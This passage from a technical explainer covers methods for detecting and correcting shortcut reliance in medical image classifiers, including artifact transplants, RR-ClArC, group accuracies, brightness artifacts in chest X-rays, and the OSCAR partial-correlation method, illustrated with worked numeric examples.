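RR-ClArC trains the network to reduce this sensitivity, so a value of zero shows only that the training worked. The network may still use the circle if the direction doesn't match the circle's real effect on the activations. Suppose the circle raises the activations of neurons A and B by 1 each, but the direction is (1, 0). If the melanoma score is 2A + 2B, the sensitivity is 2 and the circle adds 4 points. Retraining could change the score to 4B, which would reduce the sensitivity to zero, but the circle would still add 4 points.

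The direction in this example has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true change, higher than the 0.62 of the best match Bareeva and colleagues found for reflections on skin images. A classifier can therefore show low sensitivity along a computed direction and still react strongly to the artifact itself.

Artifact relevance also varies between network designs for reasons that have little to do with how much they rely on the artifact. The three networks tested with the black circle have almost the same false positive rate, but their artifact relevance ranges from 0.16 to 0.55. With the timestamp, the vision transformer makes the most false positives of the three but has the lowest artifact relevance. The researchers have doubts about LRP on vision transformers, so the low values may reflect the heatmap method.

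### Choosing a measure

The false positive rate on altered images is usually the most relevant number for someone deciding whether to use a classifier, because it measures the error that would affect patients. If the artifact accompanies a benign class, a false positive is a missed cancer. The altered test set is a worst case, since every image contains the artifact. If 2 percent of a clinic's harmless lesions are photographed with a black circle, ResNet50's 83-point rise in false positive rate would add false alarms for about 1.7 percent of harmless lesions. A classifier that reacts less to a very common artifact could do more harm.

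To judge a correction, the developer needs the accuracy on clean and altered images separately, because the difference between them can shrink when accuracy on clean images drops. P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy on images with circles from 0.25 to 0.58 but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42. Adding a circle no longer reduces the network's accuracy, but only because its accuracy on clean images fell so far.

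Artifact relevance shows only where in an image the evidence for an answer came from. It works on unaltered photographs, so covered moles and pasted edges don't affect it. Comparisons are safest when the network, artifact and heatmap method stay the same. Even then, relevance can remain high after the artifact has stopped changing answers, as the toy example with the text shows.

TCAV and the sensitivity it is based on show whether the output responds to one direction in one layer. They require no mask and may help a developer find which layer passes the artifact on. The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so their size should be reported with it.

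A developer shouldn't judge a correction method by a measure that the method itself optimised. RR-ClArC, for example, optimises sensitivity, and the penalty in RRR tends to lower the relevance inside the mask. When the measures conflict, the classifier's predictions on altered images deserve the most weight, provided that a control with plain skin or a reference network has ruled out damage from the pasting.

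### Measuring by groups

A developer can also measure reliance without altering images, by comparing the classifier's accuracy on different groups of real images. Delzer and Bender did this in their reproducibility study, published in April 2026. They divided each dataset into four groups by class and by whether the correlated feature is present. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest.

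Most of the experiments used deliberately small and biased datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation, the stage when developers choose between versions of a network. In the version called symmetric, 98 percent of one class has the feature and 98 percent of the other class lacks it. Only the follicle dataset keeps its natural proportions. The table shows the uncorrected networks' results in percent.

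| Class to recognise | Correlated feature | Validation accuracy | Test, average group | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| Cancer in tissue or not | Colouring typical of one hospital | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Size of follicle | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

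A rule that uses only the background brightness would score 98 percent on the validation images of squares, 50 percent on average over the groups, and zero in the worst group. The network's results are close to all three. Its accuracy on the training images did not reveal this reliance on the background either, because the network had memorised the few exceptions and classified every training image correctly, even in its worst group.

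The researchers could also use the squares to measure reliance almost completely. Only two brightness values matter in these images, so they could generate a picture for every combination and map where the network's answer changes. If the network worked correctly, the boundary would be vertical, at a square brightness of 0.5. The actual boundary was nearly horizontal, so the network was ignoring the square and classifying the background. This kind of map can't be made for a photograph of a mole, because nobody can list all the features that matter.

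Group accuracies compare different images, so a gap can arise because one group is harder to classify, as happened with the band-aids in the first ISIC experiments. The average group accuracy can also rise while accuracy on the worst group falls. For blond hair, one correction method raised the average from 72.7 to 73.1 percent but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 38.2 to 35.8 percent.

The most serious obstacle in the study was that each of the two rare groups had only two validation images. Classifying one more image correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over all groups by 12.5. A network whose true accuracy on a rare group is 70 percent has a 49 percent chance of getting both images right and a 9 percent chance of getting both wrong. Delzer and Bender conclude that choosing between networks on this basis is inherently unreliable.

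The researchers ran most correction methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which contain errors. On the squares, RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 86.8 percent with SpRAy's labels and only 79.6 percent with the true ones, even though the errors should have made its results worse. The researchers attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups.

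The labels were also hard to obtain. SpRAy didn't produce usable labels for either version of the blond-hair dataset, and it needed extensive tuning on some other datasets. The researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know about the correlated feature could have obtained the same clusters.

The correction method that did best in the study avoids group labels altogether. Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets when the other methods used true labels. Software changes each image just enough to flip the network's answer, and an expert then judges whether the class has really changed. If the software turned "not smiling" into "smiling" by darkening the watermark, the expert will say that it hasn't. (In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data took the expert's place.)

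Feedback accuracy is the share of changes that the expert accepts, and it can measure reliance when nobody has labelled the artifact. A low value is informative because the expert can see in the rejected images which feature the software changed. A high value is weaker evidence because the software may have flipped each answer in a legitimate way, such as opening the mouth into a smile, and left the watermark unchanged even though the network also responds to it.

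## Artifacts that no mask can isolate

An artifact is localisable if a mask can cover it without also covering evidence for the task. A timestamp in the corner of an endoscopy image is localisable. Transplants, artifact relevance and RRR all depend on artifacts being localisable, because they treat the pixels inside the mask as the artifact and the pixels outside as everything else.

A brighter exposure, a colour cast or a scanner's noise affects the whole image, so a complete mask is 1 everywhere. The transplant formula $x' = m \circ d + (1 - m) \circ x$ then reduces to $x' = d$, and the "altered" image is another patient's X-ray. Artifact relevance would be 100 percent for every network, whether or not it used the brightness, and RRR would penalise a network for using anything in the image.

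Other artifacts occupy the same pixels as the evidence. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour depended on the digit. It classified 99.9 percent of coloured test digits correctly, but only 38.4 percent of ordinary ones. A network trained on ordinary digits scored 96.9 percent on the coloured ones, so the colour doesn't make them hard to recognise. But the colour lies on the strokes, so a mask of it also captures the digit's shape.

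Ink drawn across a mole causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Pahde and colleagues warn that masking out such an artifact may remove information the classifier needs. The ink and the mole share pixels but may activate different neurons, so this overlap is different from entanglement.

An artifact can also be a relation between objects, such as the size of the "L" marker relative to the hand. Or it can be invisible to people, so nobody can outline it or check an outline that software drew.

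### Brightness in chest X-rays

Pahde and colleagues brightened 10 percent of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, then brightened every test image. The last column of the table is an estimate from their figures.

| Network | Accuracy | False positive rate | Share of enlarged hearts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.83 → 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| ResNet50 | 0.81 → 0.42 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.47 → 0.93 |
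| Vision transformer | 0.80 → 0.25 | 0.12 → 0.97 | 0.53 → 1 (assumed) |

If $p$ is the share of test images with an enlarged heart, $r$ the share of these that the network detects, and $F$ its false positive rate, its accuracy is

$$A = p\,r + (1 - p)(1 - F) .$$

On brightened images, the vision transformer labels 97 percent of the hearts that are not enlarged as enlarged, so it presumably detects nearly all the hearts that are. Setting $r$ to 1 gives a $p$ of about 0.23, and the formula then gives the remaining values of $r$. Rounding in the published figures could shift those values by about five points.

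Brightening therefore makes the networks detect many more of the enlarged hearts, but also raise many false alarms. If it had only hidden the evidence, detection should not have improved. The vision transformer's accuracy of 0.25 is close to the 0.23 that a classifier would get by labeling every heart as enlarged.

As with the circle and the timestamp, there are no results from a reference network, but the corrected networks' scores show that a network can cope with brightened images. After correction with RR-ClArC, ResNet50 scored 0.82 on the original images and 0.79 on the brightened ones, and VGG16 scored 0.83 and 0.82. The vision transformer's score improved only from 0.25 to 0.31.

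The same tables give no artifact relevance for brightness and no results for correction with RRR, because Pahde and colleagues consider this artifact impossible to localise. Measuring the fall in accuracy and the false positive rate does not require a mask, so the networks' reliance on brightness is as measurable as their reliance on the timestamp.

Brightness may also be mixed with evidence about the heart. Removing the brightness direction from all of ResNet50's activations lowered accuracy on the original images from 0.81 to 0.72. Removing it only for images that seemed to contain the artifact left that accuracy at 0.81. Both versions scored 0.76 on brightened images.

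### An "L" of the wrong size

The "L" on a hand X-ray has a clear outline, and a mask can cover it completely. Suppose the lead letter is 12 millimetres tall, a small child's hand is 90 millimetres long, and a teenager's is 180. If software scales both hands to 180 pixels long, the letter is 24 pixels tall beside the child's hand and 12 beside the teenager's.

If we replace the teenager's letter with one 24 pixels tall, a lower age estimate suggests that the classifier uses the letter's size.

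If we instead paste in a 12-pixel letter from another teenager's X-ray, the shortcut gives the same answer as before, so a classifier would pass this test whether it relies entirely on the letter or ignores it. The right-sized letter is still useful as a control, because a change in the estimate would show that the pasting itself has an effect.

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues took letters from randomly chosen X-rays, so some came from the right age band and others from the wrong one. If the five age bands were equally common, a fifth of the letters would come from the right band and would hardly mislead the classifier. The measured effect therefore understates the effect of wrong-sized letters. Even so, accuracy fell from 75.9 to 66.6 percent for ResNet-18 and from 78.1 to 73.6 percent for EfficientNet-B0, and it fell by more for VGG-16.

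The researchers also used masks of the letter to retrain VGG-16 with RRR. Artifact relevance fell from 29.6 to 9.6 percent, but accuracy on the altered images rose only from 62.2 to 65.7 percent. Part of the remaining loss may come from letters that cover bones. Another possible reason is that the mask covers only the letter's current shape. If the letter grew, background pixels just outside the mask would turn white, and RRR doesn't penalise the network for reacting to those pixels.

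It is also unclear whether the networks compare the letter with the hand. Because the images show all hands at a similar size, the letter's height in pixels is almost as good a clue as its relative size. To find out which one a classifier uses, an auditor could shrink the hand and leave the letter at 12 pixels. A classifier that measures only the letter shouldn't change its estimate, but one that compares the two should give a lower age. A shrunken hand might look younger anyway, so the auditor should repeat the test on images with no letter. If the classifier does compare them, some of the relevance may fall on the hand's outline, where artifact relevance would count it as legitimate evidence.

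### Signals that people can't see

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical scans, which clinical experts can't do from the same images. Its preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 for recognising Black patients on chest X-rays, and still 0.96 to 0.98 when the training and test images came from different collections. The AUC was 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.84 for mammograms.

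The researchers tested whether simpler features could explain how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, breast density and age together with 0.61, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. When the researchers removed information about bone density from chest X-rays, the networks' AUC was still 0.94 to 0.96. Networks could also predict race from cropped and noisy images, and the preprint reports that performance persisted across all anatomical regions. A mask over any one part of the image would therefore leave the signal available elsewhere.

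Researchers disagree somewhat about what the networks detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race, and that the race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. It suggests that such predictions rely on known differences between patient groups. This could be compatible with the X-ray results, because several weak clues together can be much more informative than any one of them, and ultrasound may contain fewer clues.

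As examples other than race, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predict smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina.

If a disease were more common among Black patients in a training set, a network could use signs of race as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and radiologists couldn't notice this by looking at the images. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease and another trained to re-identify patients, froze both, and trained only a new final layer on each to predict race. The AUCs were 0.83 to 0.86, so both networks contained information about race, but this doesn't mean the disease network had used it for its diagnoses.

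Achara and colleagues, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), give a reason for this caution. They trained one ResNet50 on chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs occurred almost only in women, and another on balanced data. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the activations of either network, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91. Yet the balanced network was substantially more accurate on its worst group of patients. (With another network design, InceptionV3, the AUCs were further apart, at 0.88 and 0.76.)

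### Local and diffuse shortcuts compared

Researchers have rarely put a localisable shortcut and a diffuse one into the same images. Dagaev and colleagues did so in 2021 with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

The local shortcut was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The diffuse shortcut was a faint, fixed pattern of random noise over the whole image, different for each class. In each case, 30 percent of the training images contained the shortcut. Every image in the congruent test set had the line or noise of its own class, and every image in the incongruent set had that of the other class. A third, neutral test set contained unaltered photographs.

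Networks trained in the ordinary way had very high accuracy on the congruent images and low accuracy on the incongruent ones, whether the shortcut was the noise or the line. The images differ only in the added shortcut, so this is strong evidence that networks can rely on a diffuse artifact that people hardly notice.

The researchers then tried to prevent this without using the shortcut's location. They trained a very small network, which could learn little beyond simple features, and used its errors to weight the images for a larger one. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct class, the weight is

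$$w = 1 - p(y \mid x) .$$

An image that the small network classifies correctly with 98 percent confidence gets a weight of 0.02, so it barely affects the larger network's training. After training, the larger network was about equally accurate on all three test sets.

The weights also helped to identify the affected images. A simple classifier given only an image's weight was right about whether the image contained a shortcut in 91.5 percent of cases for the line and 90.4 percent for the noise. Always answering "no shortcut" would be right 70 percent of the time, since that share of the images had none. With weights from a full-sized network, the classifier did no better than that.

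So the diffuse shortcut was almost as easy to detect as the local one, although no mask could have isolated it. But the noise was identical in every affected image of a class, whereas real scanner noise varies between exposures. The experiment also used tiny photographs and network designs that were already several years old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current medical classifiers.

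In December 2025, Achara and colleagues made another comparison, using correlations with a person's sex or gender instead of inserted artifacts. In the biased training sets, almost all the blond people in photographs of faces were women, as were almost all the patients with fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each dataset, the researchers trained one network on the biased data, a second on more balanced data, and a third to recognise sex or gender. They divided the images into regions and, for each network, ranked the regions by average heatmap score. Then they measured how closely the biased network's ranking matched the third network's, after subtracting what the balanced network's ranking could explain.

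With ResNet50, the correlation was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for X-rays. As the researchers made the training data less biased, the correlation became negative for faces but only approached zero for X-rays. They take this to suggest that the cues for gender lie in particular parts of the face, while the cues for sex are spread across the X-ray, perhaps partly through the shadow of breast tissue, but they aren't certain the X-ray cues are diffuse. With InceptionV3, the maps suggested a more local cue in the same X-rays, so the network's design may affect how spread out a shortcut is.

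### Telling a meaningless mask from a good one

Pahde and colleagues show bias-score heatmaps for brightened X-rays but don't use the heatmaps as masks. Otsu's method would turn these heatmaps into masks as easily as any others.

Suppose a four-pixel image has brightness values of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and its bias score is its average brightness. Adding 40 to every pixel raises the score from 50 to 90. LRP divides the 90 into 15, 20, 25 and 30, and Otsu's method keeps the last two pixels. The mask therefore covers the brighter half of the image, even though the brightness was added equally everywhere. In a chest X-ray, that half would probably include the heart and spine, so the mask could look anatomically sensible and cover the evidence the classifier should use.

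A heatmap that spreads across the image is a quick warning that a mask may not isolate the artifact. Here the mask covers 50 percent of the image and contains 61 percent of the score, so the ratio of score to area is 1.2. A mask that covered 2 percent of the image and contained half of the score would have a ratio of 25. Thresholding always selects the highest scores, so even a meaningless mask has a ratio above 1, and an auditor should compare the mask's ratio with the ratio for masks from randomly shuffled labels. A low ratio isn't conclusive, because even a perfect mask of a real dark frame that covers 37 percent of an image can't have a ratio above 2.7.

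The auditor can also make masks from several layers and check whether they overlap. A mask that moves from the ribs to the collarbone between neighbouring layers is suspicious. However, masks of real artifacts also differ between layers, as they did for the timestamp, and a meaningless mask can be stable across layers. In the four-pixel example, every layer that responded to brightness in this way would produce the same mask.

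Removing the masked region is more informative, especially if the auditor also removes the rest of the artifact separately. The table compares the brightened image with one in which a local artifact adds 80 to each of the last two pixels. Both images have a bias score of 90, and Otsu's method gives them the same mask.

| Bias score after the change | Brightness added everywhere | Artifact in the last two pixels |
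|---|---|---|
| Nothing restored | 90 | 90 |
| Masked pixels restored to their original values | 70 | 50 |
| Other pixels restored | 70 | 90 |
| All pixels restored | 50 | 50 |

For the local artifact, restoring the masked pixels removes the entire effect, and restoring the other pixels removes none of it. The mask doesn't isolate the brightness artifact, because each half of the image accounts for half of the effect.

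Researchers can restore original pixels only for controlled artifacts. With a real artifact, they have to fill the region with something else, and a poor choice can make a meaningless mask look good. If we black out the masked half of the brightened image, the score falls by 55, compared with 35 for the other half. The mask seems to matter more only because its pixels were brighter. Filling the region from a similar clean image would reduce this problem.

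This check should use the bias score, preferably from a different layer or network than the one that produced the mask. If the auditor looked only at the diagnosis, an accurate mask could seem meaningless because the classifier ignores the artifact. The check also can't detect a relation. For example, the "L" marker would pass because removing the letter removes the artifact, but the result wouldn't show that the letter's size was the clue.

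Achara and colleagues tested their maps in a similar way. They used the maps to weaken regions of the network's last feature maps that seemed tied to sex or gender, and to strengthen regions that seemed tied to the task. As a control, they repeated the procedure with ten shuffled maps, made by moving the original map's values to distant positions. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

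| Network and images | No map | Original map | Shuffled maps, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| ResNet50, X-rays | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

The map for ResNet50 on faces clearly marks regions that matter, because the same values shuffled to other places have almost no effect. On X-rays, the original maps hardly change the result. Results from the shuffled maps also had a standard deviation of 15 points for ResNet50, so ResNet50's gain of about four points on X-rays is weak evidence that the map had found the right regions. A diffuse shortcut would explain the small effect on X-rays, but Achara and colleagues suggest the cause may be that fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place, so one map for all patients can't strengthen the right region in each.

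## Testing for reliance without a mask

A mask can't outline raised brightness, but a developer can test for reliance on it by brightening an X-ray and running the classifier again. This test is easy because brightening is a known operation on pixels. For other artifacts without a usable mask, the developer has to change something else, such as the network's activations, the choice of test images or the training data.

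### Applying the artifact to the whole image

The simplest test without a mask applies the artifact's transformation $T$ to every test image $x$ and compares the classifier's answers on $x$ and $T(x)$. The brightness experiments on chest X-rays used this test. It requires only the classifier's outputs and doesn't cover any part of the original image.

Anders and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits, which are normally white on black. They trained ten networks, one for each digit. In each network's training data, a fifth of the images of its digit had a distinct colour, and all other images were white. The researchers then coloured every test image. The networks had been 98 to 99 percent accurate on white digits. On coloured digits, the accuracy of the networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 fell below 30 percent, and they tended to predict the digit that had been coloured in training. The networks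 for 2 and 4 had barely learned the shortcut, although colour was just as frequent in their training data.

Even the network for 2 lost some accuracy, but its errors didn't concentrate on the digit 2. Colour was probably just unfamiliar to it. To make the networks ignore colour, the researchers then trained each one further with colour on a fifth of the images of every digit. Afterwards the networks did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. This suggests that colour doesn't hide the information needed to recognise a digit, so the earlier losses came from what the networks had learned.

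Developers rarely know a real artifact's transformation this exactly. For the colour cast of one scanner, they could estimate it by matching the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of each colour channel between scanners A and B:

$$T(x) = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(x - \mu_A) + \mu_B .$$

If red averages 150 with a spread of 20 on scanner A, and 170 with a spread of 30 on scanner B, a red value of 160 from scanner A becomes 185. But if scanner B's hospital treats more cancers, its averages also reflect the colour of tumours, so the transformation also transfers evidence for the diagnosis. Using only healthy tissue to calculate the averages would reduce this problem.

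Strong transformations also destroy detail. Adding 40 to pixel values of 230 and 250 turns both into 255, the maximum in an ordinary image file, so the contrast between them disappears. Trying several strengths helps, as does darkening the images as a control. If darkening also raises the score for disease, the network may be reacting to unusual exposure in general.

### Adding the artifact to the activations

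When nobody can write down the transformation, a developer can add the artifact inside the network, using an artifact direction fitted to labelled images. Anders and colleagues do this in their framework, Class Artifact Compensation. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mathbf{z}$ holds the average activations of the artifact images, the altered activations are

$$\mathbf{a}' = (I - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top})\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z} .$$

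This moves the image along the direction to the average position of the artifact images and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The remaining layers then compute an output from $\mathbf{a}'$. The average change in the output over many clean images measures the network's sensitivity to the artifact. A simpler version adds the difference between the average activations of artifact images and clean ones.

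In the two-neuron example with rulers and hair, the results depend on the direction. Neuron A responds to thin lines and neuron B to hair, and a real ruler adds 2 to A's activation.

| Clean image | With a real ruler | Difference of averages added | Moved along the linear classifier's direction, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hair, (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Hair, (3, 3) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | (4, 2) |

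Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so no image could produce the activations (1, −1) in them. The activations (4, 2) are possible, but a ruler doesn't cause them. In both rows the upper layers receive activations that don't represent a ruler, so their output is weak evidence of how they respond to rulers. The difference of averages is exact here only because hair is equally common in both groups.

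A developer can catch some impossible activations by checking for negative values. It is also worth measuring how far each altered point lies from the nearest real image with the artifact. If real artifact images lie much closer to one another than the altered points do to any of them, the test is probably feeding the network something it would never encounter. (This check is a suggestion, and passing it wouldn't prove that the activations are realistic.)

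Anders and colleagues applied the method to four artifacts in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs: a cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, a border around mountain bikes, a coloured pattern on ocarinas, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. They further trained two versions of a VGG-16 network, one with the artifact direction mixed into its activations and one without. When they then added the direction to the activations for every validation image, the first version did far better than the second with all four artifacts.

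The heatmaps didn't always match the test results. Neither version stopped using the full coloured pattern on the ocarinas, so a network can become insensitive to a direction and still rely on the artifact that the direction was supposed to represent. The training and the test had both used the same direction. Anders and colleagues note that the result holds only if the direction represents the artifact correctly.

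### Images that show only the artifact

A developer without access to the activations can collect real photographs that contain the artifact but no object of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues published one such collection, Spurious ImageNet, in 2023. If a classifier labels a photograph of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird", the feeder alone was enough to produce that label. The photographs are unedited and the activations are unaltered, so the result can't be due to the edge of a pasted patch or an unrealistic input.

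The classifier still has to output one of its classes, even if none of them fits. With a thousand classes, "hummingbird" is an unlikely answer by chance, so a high rate of it is evidence of reliance on the artifact. With two classes, a high rate is harder to interpret, so photographs without the artifact are as important as those with it. For example, if a classifier labels 90 percent of photographs of a band-aid on healthy skin as benign, but also 88 percent of photographs of plain healthy skin, the band-aid has almost no effect on the rate.

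Even a clear result shows only how the network behaves without other evidence. A network might classify a band-aid on bare skin as benign and still correctly classify a melanoma beside a band-aid. Unlike these photographs, transplants directly test the network on such conflicting evidence. Photographing the artifact alone also doesn't work for a brightness shift, because a photograph can't show brightness without showing something else.

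### Varying what the network encodes

If the suspected artifact is an attribute such as the patient's sex, a developer can compare accuracy between groups of real images, but a gap may only mean that one group is harder to classify. To address this, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, train several versions of a network, each with a second output that predicts the attribute. Training pushes the layers shared by both outputs to encode the attribute more strongly in some versions and less strongly in others. The researchers then check whether unfairness between the groups rises and falls with the encoding.

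The following figures are invented.

| How well the activations predict sex (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy between women and men, clinic 1 | 2 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| Gap in accuracy between women and men, clinic 2 | 6 points | 5 points | 6 points |

At clinic 1 the gap follows the encoding, as expected if the network relies on a shortcut. At clinic 2 the gap has another cause, perhaps poorer images of one group. Achara and colleagues report that networks for clinical tasks often encode attributes such as age or sex, but that this does not always cause unfair predictions. When they removed the direction for the sensitive attribute from their biased networks, classification performance didn't change. The networks may not have used the direction, or they may also have encoded the attribute elsewhere.

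Shortcut testing requires new training runs, so it evaluates a training method more than it evaluates any particular finished network. A developer who bought a classifier can't use shortcut testing on it.

### OSCAR: comparing three networks

OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, works on a finished network but compares it with two others. It produced the comparison between faces and chest X-rays in the previous section. The steps are:

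1. Train a balanced network to do the same task on data in which the attribute is about equally common in both classes. Train an attribute network on the same data to predict the attribute.
2. Compute a heatmap of every test image for each of the three networks.
3. Divide all heatmaps into the same regions and average the scores within each region. Rank the regions of each heatmap, with 1 for the most important.
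4. For each network, take the median rank of each region over all test images.
5. Compute the partial correlation between the rankings of the audited network and the attribute network, given the ranking of the balanced network.
6. Map how much each region contributed to that correlation.

A partial correlation removes whatever a third variable can explain. The software fits a straight line that predicts the audited network's ranks from the balanced network's, and records the prediction error $e_r$ for each region $r$. It does the same for the attribute network, which gives the errors $g_r$. The partial correlation is

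$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e_r \, g_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_r^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_r g_r^2}} .$$

Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair, the attribute is gender, and there are only five regions. The table shows the ranks for two possible audited networks, X and Y.

| Region | Balanced network | Attribute network | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Forehead | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
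| Mouth and chin | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clothing | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Correlation with the attribute network | | | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Partial correlation | | | −0.11 | 0.94 |

Network X relies mainly on hair, as it should. Its ordinary correlation with the attribute network is still 0.5, partly because clothing and background rank low for both. They also rank low for the balanced network, so the partial correlation removes this agreement. For Network Y, which relies on the mouth and chin, the correlation stays high.

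The map in the last step can be misleading. For network Y, the mouth contributes 4.0 of the 7.2 points in the numerator because both Y and the attribute network rank it two places higher than the balanced network's ranking predicts. Hair contributes another 1.9 points because both networks rank it lower than predicted, so the map would mark hair as a shortcut region even though network Y hardly uses it.

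With InceptionV3, the partial correlation was about 0.85 for faces and 0.79 for X-rays, lower than with ResNet50 but still high. Using grids and superpixels of different sizes changed the values by at most 0.04 for both designs. Achara and colleagues also tested brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, using 95 anatomical regions from an atlas. Nearly all the healthy people in the training data were women and nearly all the patients were men, with only 29 of 1,347 scans breaking the pattern. The partial correlation for these scans was 0.89.

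As the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, the partial correlation fell and the accuracy of the worst group rose, so the partial correlation is not high for every network. The ordinary correlation between the audited network and the attribute network changed much less, which supports the decision to subtract the balanced ranking.

The researchers tested significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. A heatmap from the last layer of a ResNet50 has only 49 positions, which the software enlarges to the size of the image. When the enlarged heatmap is divided into 256 regions, neighbouring regions have similar scores, so they aren't independent measurements. Shuffling breaks up that similarity and makes chance agreement appear rarer than it is. The researchers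 also estimated uncertainty by resampling the test images, which doesn't have this particular flaw.

The method assumes that a region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. That is reasonable for cropped faces and frontal X-rays, but less so for photographs of moles, which can appear anywhere in the image. Using medians also hides a shortcut that affects only some images.

### Grouping the shortcut maps

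*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published in August 2026, extends OSCAR by calculating the partial correlation separately for each image, which produces a shortcut map per image. A second map, the task map, shows the agreement between the audited network and the balanced one, controlling for the attribute network. The researchers keep only the positive contributions, join the two maps into one list of numbers for each image, and look for recurring patterns among the lists.

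They compare two ways of grouping. K-means assigns each image to the group with the most similar average map. Non-negative matrix factorisation instead describes each image as a mixture of patterns:

$$V \approx WH .$$

Each row of $V$ is one image's list, each row of $H$ is a pattern, and $W$ holds the amount of each pattern in each image. An image could be 70 percent "mouth and chin" and 30 percent "clothing", whereas K-means would assign it to a single cluster. The main experiments used factorisation with eight patterns.

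The tests used five datasets with a deliberate correlation in the training data: hair colour with gender in faces, fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays, bird type with background, tumour with hospital in lymph node images, and melanoma with the source collection in skin images. In one group of faces, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten people were men and eight were blond, and blond men had been rare in the training data. The published pictures aren't representative, because they show the two groups with the highest error rates. A fairer test used half of the test images to estimate each group's error rate, then ranked the other half by risk. For every dataset, the riskiest fifth contained more than a fifth of all errors.

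To see whether the maps mark regions that matter, the researchers covered an eighth of each image. For vision transformers, the table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, and how it changed. A plus sign means the gap widened.

| Images | Gap before masking | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
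| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Birds | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Lymph nodes | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

If a network used the marked shortcut regions, covering them should narrow the gap. The gap narrowed only for X-rays and skin lesions, and for skin lesions it narrowed just as much when the researchers covered the task regions. The task maps have better support, since covering the task regions usually seriously hurt performance.

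Covering the shortcut regions mostly did less harm than covering random ones, but the comparison is uneven because the shortcut masks avoided the most important task regions, while the random masks could cover them. Covering parts of an image also makes it unlike anything in the training data, as the researchers acknowledge.

They therefore also scaled the activations inside the network. They multiplied the activations at each position by a factor between 0 and 2, which was below 1 where the shortcut map dominated and above 1 where the task map did. They did this once, then recalculated the maps and suppressed the remaining shortcut regions four more times. The table again covers the vision transformers.

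| Images | Gap before | After one adjustment | After five | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Birds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Lymph nodes | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

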